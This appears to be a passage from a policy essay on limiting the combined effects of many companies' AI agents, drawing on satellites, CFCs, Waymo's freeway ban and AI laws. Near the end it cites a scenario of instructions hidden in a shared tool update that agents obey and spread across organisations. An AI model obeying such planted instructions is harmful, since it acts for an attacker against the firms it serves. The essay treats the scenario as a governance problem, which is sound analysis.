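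Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about governance open. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The free-rider example supports Pascal where the harm is cumulative. Self-regulation is more likely to work for a fault that would embarrass one company and drive away its customers.

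### No duty to add up the effects

None of these commitments makes anyone responsible for measuring what many companies' agents do together. The Seoul text comes closest because it includes a general promise to prioritise research on the risks that advanced AI poses to society, but it does not specify what to measure. According to Duball, the Accord's controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and to stop it from hacking into systems. An auditor could confirm that all six companies had working controls while their customers' agents, without hacking anything, filed more appeals than a benefits office could decide.

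Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, opens by recognising that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of the risks alone. An overseer would still need to know who is counting which harms.

The conditions that help voluntary action are also weaker for AI agents than for satellites. Six developers could watch each other fairly easily, but thousands of businesses build agents on those developers' models and decide how many to run. Customers of a business whose agents win appeals want more appeals, so they won't press it to file fewer.

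The conduct of AI companies is also harder to observe than that of satellite operators. ESA works out whether satellites have been disposed of from their orbits, which anyone with the right instruments can track. It prefers this to asking owners, some of whom might not answer. Nobody can track agents in this way. Scoring AI companies on their published policies would partly measure how much they publish, so a company that tested carefully but wrote little would score badly, and a company might score well for an impressive policy that it ignored.

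It is uncertain whether companies face a real threat of legislation. The Accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. State legislatures are passing narrower rules, and companies also face lawsuits, which may worry them more than a federal law that seems unlikely to pass.

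The Accord could still help detect cumulative harm if each auditor also confirmed the same few figures every quarter, in the same units, such as the largest number of agents running at once and the number of actions they took in each sector. The companies could mask their figures with random numbers that cancel out when the figures are added together, so that only the totals became public. This would cost them far less than limiting their products. The totals would be minimums, because they would leave out businesses that use other suppliers' models or run their own.

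## Deciding when to act and who can limit the total

An overseer has to decide in advance what to do when the total load gets too high. Otherwise, even accurate quarterly totals from every AI company would be of little use. The right level at which to act depends on how fast the load is growing and how long a restriction takes to arrange.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the load on a shared resource doubles at a steady pace. Some time passes before anyone detects a problem, and more passes before a restriction takes effect. By then,

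load when action bites = present load × 2^((detection delay + response delay) ÷ doubling time)

If the load doubles every six months, it grows eightfold during an 18-month delay. If the harm comes from pairs of agents meeting, the harm could grow 64-fold.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth over an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellites in orbit | about 2.7 years | 1.5 times |
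| Monthly submissions to arXiv since 2024 | about 2 years | 1.7 times |
| Agents in the example above | 6 months | 8 times |
| Published tool servers that can make payments, 2025 | about 2.6 months | about 130 times |

Nothing doubles forever, so the last row is not a forecast. The formula is most reliable over two or three doublings.

The benefits office can also work backwards from its spare capacity to decide when to act. It has room for 100 more appeals a day. If the number of extra appeals could grow eightfold before a restriction took effect, the office would have to act when agents were filing 12.5 extra appeals a day, with seven-eighths of its spare capacity unused. At that point, few people would believe there was a problem.

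Saving a month on detection helps exactly as much as saving a month on the response, but the response usually takes longer. A running chart can reveal a modest rise in about ten weeks, while the FCC still had no rule on the collision risk of large fleets six years after asking for comments. A trigger shortens the response because officials and companies debate what to do before it is reached. If the total delay fell from 18 months to three, the load would grow by 41 percent during that time instead of eightfold.

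### How sure to be before acting

Acting early means acting on weaker evidence, and some alarms will be false. Let P be the probability that an alarm is real, H the net harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and F the cost of restricting agents for nothing. Acting is better on average when PH is greater than (1 − P)F, which means

P > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose a month's pause on agents that pay bills would cost their users $2 million in lost service. If banks can recover most wrong payments, a justified pause might save a net $3 million, and the overseer should act once the alarm is more than 40 percent likely to be real. If nobody can recover the money, the pause might save a net $38 million, and the overseer should act once that likelihood passes 5 percent. The likelihood needed to trigger a pause should therefore be lower for permanent harm than for a backlog that staff can clear later.

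Whether the restriction can be undone also matters. Stopping new deployments for a month is much less disruptive than withdrawing agents that people already rely on, so an overseer can set a low trigger for a freeze and a higher one for withdrawal. The level for lifting a restriction should be lower than the level for imposing it. Otherwise, the restriction would switch on and off repeatedly when the load hovers around the trigger.

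This reasoning can be abused, because anyone who assumes a large enough H can justify stopping almost anything. The benefits lost by stopping can also be permanent, as when someone misses an appeal deadline because their agent was paused. The overseer should publish the values of H and F used to set each trigger so that others can dispute them.

### Dividing a cap

A cap is the most direct way to limit a total, but someone has to divide it among the companies. Suppose the benefits office sets a limit of 10,000 agents when company A runs 8,000, B runs 4,000 and C is about to start. Shares based on past use would give A about 6,700 and B about 3,300, leaving C nothing. If companies expected this rule, they would rush to deploy agents before the counting date. Equal shares would encourage A to split into several companies. An auction would let C in, but would favour whoever has the most money.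 The office could let companies trade their shares and reserve a tenth of the cap for newcomers, although a large company might still buy shares just to keep rivals out.

The office must be able to count whatever it caps and know who is responsible for it. Appeals are a better unit than agents, because an operator could stay under a limit on agents by having each one file more appeals. A limit per participant, such as arXiv's two papers a month, doesn't cap the total.

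### Charging for each unit

A fee lets operators decide how many units are worth running. *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) models a yearly fee on every satellite in low orbit. The fee makes each owner pay for the collision risk its satellite adds for others, which removes the incentive to launch too many.

"Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry" (2020) combines a model of how satellites and debris accumulate with a model of how many satellites companies would launch for profit. It then calculates the launch rates that would make the whole industry most valuable and the fee that would lead companies to choose them. The fee would start at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rise by roughly 14 percent a year, to around $235,000 in 2040. Those amounts are 0.7 and 11 percent of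 the average yearly profit from a satellite in 2015. The fee would raise the industry's long-run value from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion.

Waiting is expensive in this model too. If the fee starts in 2025, the industry is worth about $300 billion less in 2040 than if the fee had started in 2020. If it starts in 2035, the loss is about $700 billion.

Removing debris is a poor substitute. Even if half of all debris disappeared every year at no cost, the industry would recover at most 9.5 percent of the value it loses by launching too much. Safer orbits attract more launches, which bring the risk back. The same could happen at the benefits office if it hired more clerks, since shorter waits would make more appeals worth filing.

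Rao and colleagues call their projections order-of-magnitude approximations. Their data end in 2017, before the megaconstellations, and they think the dollar amounts are probably too high for small satellites. A company that owns most of the satellites in a shell already bears much of the risk it creates there, so a single flat fee would overcharge it. But the model excludes runaway chains of collisions, so it probably understates the fee's value.

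The timing of a fee affects who can compete. A charge at launch deters newcomers and gives existing operators a reason to leave old satellites up, whereas a yearly charge falls on newcomers and existing operators alike. Each country could keep the money it collects, but countries would have to agree on the rate, or operators would register wherever it was lowest. Some Pacific island states do something similar by leasing tuna-fishing days at a common minimum price.

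Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging AI agents a fee to write to a shared database. The fee would be high for text that is 95 percent redundant with what is already there and low for new, verifiable information. Setting the fee requires software that can judge usefulness, and they concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable. A worse problem with a fee on benefit appeals is that companies might pass it on to applicants who can't afford it.

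Whether a fee or a cap is better depends partly on how the harm grows as the total rises. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this choice for regulators who don't know what it costs companies to cut back. Such a regulator may set a fee that leads to the wrong quantity or a cap that leads to the wrong cost. A fee is therefore safer when each extra unit does about as much harm as the last, which may be true of small amounts of metal in the air. A cap suits a queue of appeals, where the harm rises steeply once appeals exceed capacity.

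### Rate limits and circuit breakers

When agents react to each other, harm can spread within minutes, too fast for a fee or a yearly cap to stop it. American stock exchanges have a *circuit breaker* for this. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent it ends for the day.

Tomašev and colleagues propose similar steps for markets of agents. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking over a resource, would first raise charges or slow access for the agents involved. In the worst case, all non-essential activity would pause until someone had classified the problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company also set hard limits on how fast its own agents act, how often they call a tool and how much they consume in total. They warn that choosing these limits is not trivial.

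The market's operator needs a live count of actions and must be able to tell a dangerous surge from an ordinary busy morning. Limits on each agent don't cap the total if the number of agents grows. Pausing activity also creates a backlog. If agents normally send 1,000 requests a minute, an hour's halt leaves 60,000 waiting, and releasing them all at once could cause another halt. Agents that can predict a halt may hurry to act before it. Researchers have looked for this "magnet effect" on stock exchanges, with mixed results. If the marketplace's owner runs its own agents, it might exempt them from these controls as essential.

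### Requiring different models

A cap or a fee does little about a shared fault, because ten thousand agents on one model can all fail together even if the cap or fee was set carefully. A regulator could instead limit the share of agents in a critical service that run on any one model.

The benefit is easy to estimate. If model i runs a share sᵢ of the agents, and r is the correlation between different models' failures, the variance of the shared failures is proportional to

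r + (1 − r) × (sum of sᵢ²)

With one model, this equals 1. With four equally used models that fail independently, it falls to 0.25, which halves the typical swing. If r is 0.5, it falls only to 0.625, and the swing shrinks by about a fifth. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often give the same wrong answer, which is a serious problem for this rule. The regulator would therefore have to test how often models fail together.

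This rule guarantees smaller suppliers some customers. But their models may make more mistakes in routine use, and some may be built on the market leader's model anyway.

### Recall

A recall withdraws or repairs every copy of a faulty version. It works best when the operator knows which version each unit runs and can update every unit remotely. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and kept them off highways until it had updated their software.

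A recall can fix a defective model, but it doesn't help when agents work as designed and the harm comes from how many there are. It also can't remove copies of a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a popular model cuts off everyone who depends on it at once, which is itself a correlated failure. Large customers can afford to keep a second model ready, but small ones may have to stop work.

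### How governments limited CFCs

Governments have capped a cumulative harm worldwide at least once, in the case of ozone depletion. No single refrigerator or aerosol spray endangered the ozone layer, and nobody could have traced the loss of an ozone molecule to a particular product.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere |
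| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 1985 | Countries agree in Vienna to cooperate on research, without limits; two months later, British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1987 | The Montreal Protocol requires richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs, then halve it by the end of the century |
| 1989 | The limits enter into force |
| 1990 | Governments decide to end these uses by 2000 and create a fund for poorer countries |
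| 1992 | They bring the deadline forward to 1996 |

Fifteen years passed between the hypothesis and a binding worldwide limit. The delay did less damage than it might have because production of the main CFCs stopped growing rapidly after 1974, partly because people turned against spray cans. Even so, CFCs last for decades in the air, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state around 2066. By comparison, a load that doubled every six months would double thirty times in fifteen years.

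Governments didn't wait for certainty. They signed the protocol while researchers were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole. But they had several advantages:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Officials could count production at the factory and didn't need to find every refrigerator.
- **Substitutes.** Companies expected to be able to make replacements, and a worldwide limit gave them a market.
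- **A penalty for staying out.** Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a free rider lost customers.
- **Help for poorer countries.** They had ten extra years, and later money for the change.
- **Easy tightening.** Members could strengthen the limits on listed chemicals after each scientific review without negotiating a new treaty.
- **Independent measurement.** In 2018, air samples revealed new emissions of a banned CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China.

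Few producers make the most capable AI models, which is encouraging. But people can copy a downloaded model for free, and no instrument can detect agents the way one can detect a gas in the air. An agent that files appeals also has no obvious substitute, unless the office simplifies its forms. The tightening procedure is probably the most useful part to copy, since a regulator could start with a loose limit and a fixed date for reviewing it.

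### Waymo's freeway restriction

California acted much faster against a single fleet. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, issued the June recall and resumed freeway service in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In early November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

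On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways. The DMV called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and stressed that they had happened despite earlier corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

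There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by an American road-safety institute, which found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The reduction was 81 percent for crashes with injuries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own later figure of 82 percent, or 841 fewer injury crashes. That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

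These results don't contradict the DMV's decision. The institute's data end in December 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. An average over millions of ordinary miles is also weak evidence about rare situations with people standing on the road. The DMV acted on a precursor to harm, much as satellite operators act on close approaches. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, but three cars made the same mistake at one site, and the summer's fix had evidently not been enough.

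The restriction could still lead to deaths or injuries if passengers switched to human drivers. Waymo's figures, which cover about 271 million miles, imply roughly three injury crashes avoided per million miles. The reduction on freeways is unknown and probably smaller, because human drivers crash less often per mile there. The DMV limited this risk by restricting the cars only on freeways, which seems a sensible use of a narrow, reversible measure.

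The condition for lifting the restriction is less satisfactory. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, but the public statements give no number. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied, realistic closures without an incursion would rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. If a target of that kind were published, everyone would know when the restriction should end.

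A regulator can also restrict only the companies it has data on. The institute could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026). A trigger based on crashes per mile would therefore have applied only to Waymo, the company that published its mileage. Requiring every company to report the same data would remove that unfairness.

The DMV's order limits one company, but California's new rules also allow limits on all of them. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. An operator whose cars violate the closure can lose its permit. This limits the total number of driverless cars on a street without anyone having to decide which company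 caused the problem.

### What AI laws cover

No AI law gives a regulator such direct control over the combined effects of many companies' agents. The main laws place duties on individual developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Does it reach harm that no single developer causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for these models apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Partly, through each developer's own risk assessment |
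| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No duty to add up effects across developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, since each audit covers one developer |

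The details about New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those about Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The EU's law comes closest, because it lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the law defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that less advanced models can also cause widespread disruption, especially when they are deeply built into important services. Less advanced models are also capable enough to produce a flood of benefit appeals.

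They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they depend on reach, which is closer to what matters for a cumulative harm. But the Act judges each service separately, so ten services with 40 million users each would all fall below that threshold.

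SB 53 is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a *single incident* involving certain dangerous conduct by a model. If agents wrongly cost a million people $2,000 each in separate transactions, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would have caused them. The single-incident requirement fits the law's purpose, because the legislature was concerned with disasters. It would also be unfair to hold one developer responsible for the number of agents that its rivals' customers run.

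Incident reports could still help if regulators pooled them and looked for small events that recur across companies. Whoever controls the shared resource is more likely to have the power to limit the total. A benefits ministry can change its filing rules, a competition authority can investigate prices, and a transport agency can close a road, all without regulating AI models.

### Where one firm's reach ends

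A single firm's power to stop agents shrinks across the three tiers of governance that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

| Tier | Example | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own claims agents | The insurer can stop all of them |
| Federated governance | Several firms' agents in a marketplace with agreed rules | Each firm can stop its own; the marketplace can suspend any participant |
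| Open environment | Agents that deal with strangers across the internet | Each firm can stop its own, and nobody can stop them all |

In an open environment, a careful firm can treat every outside agent as untrusted, limit how much it stakes on any one of them, and deal only within systems it trusts, but it can't protect the resource from everyone else. Reid and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hides instructions in an update to a tool that many firms' agents use. Some agents obey them and others pass them on, and within hours the instructions are running at dozens of organisations with no business relationship. Model registries, marketplaces and identity providers would have to coordinate to stop this, but no standards body has brought them together. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it mistakenly halted other people's business.

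A firm's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are, so the owner of a shared resource can change the tier by setting conditions on access. For example, if the benefits office accepts automated appeals only from registered deployers that agree to its rules, it moves those agents from the open tier to the federated one, at least while they deal with the office. The office can then enforce a trigger.

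### A worked trigger

The benefits office can decide 1,000 appeals a day and received 900 before agents arrived, so it can handle 100 more. It expects to need one month to confirm a rise and two months to put a limit in place. If the extra load from agents doubles every six months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(3/6), or 1.41, during those three months. The office therefore has to act at about 100 ÷ 1.41 = 71 extra appeals a day, which it rounds down to 70.

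| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Appeals submitted per working day from all sources, averaged over four weeks |
| Baseline | 900 a day, adjusted for the season using records from before agents arrived |
| Threshold | 970 a day, with at least half of the rise coming from agents, according to registrations and a random sample of applicants |
| Responsible body | The head of the appeals office, under a rule the benefits ministry has already adopted; an outside auditor checks the count |
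| Action | Accept at most 70 automated appeals a day for processing, chosen by lottery among applicants; hold the rest |
| Protection for applicants | Held appeals keep their filing date, urgent cases go straight through, and anyone can still file in person |
| Condition for lifting | Submissions, including newly held appeals, stay below 95 percent of capacity for eight weeks and the held appeals have been cleared |
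| Expiry | The limit ends after six months unless the office publishes evidence for renewing it |

The indicator counts all appeals, so an operator can't avoid it by disguising agents as people. The disguise could still distort the estimate of how much agents contributed, so the office also samples applicants. The lottery is held among applicants, so a large company gets no reserved share and a new one can start at any time. If the office hired more clerks, capacity would rise and the limit could end even if submissions didn't fall.

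A false alarm would make some applicants wait longer, but they would keep their legal position. This harm is fairly small, which justifies acting before the queue is full. Without the trigger and with the original 18-month delay, the extra load would grow from 70 appeals a day to 560. By the time the limit took effect, the office would be receiving 1,460 appeals a day and its backlog would be growing by 460 a day.
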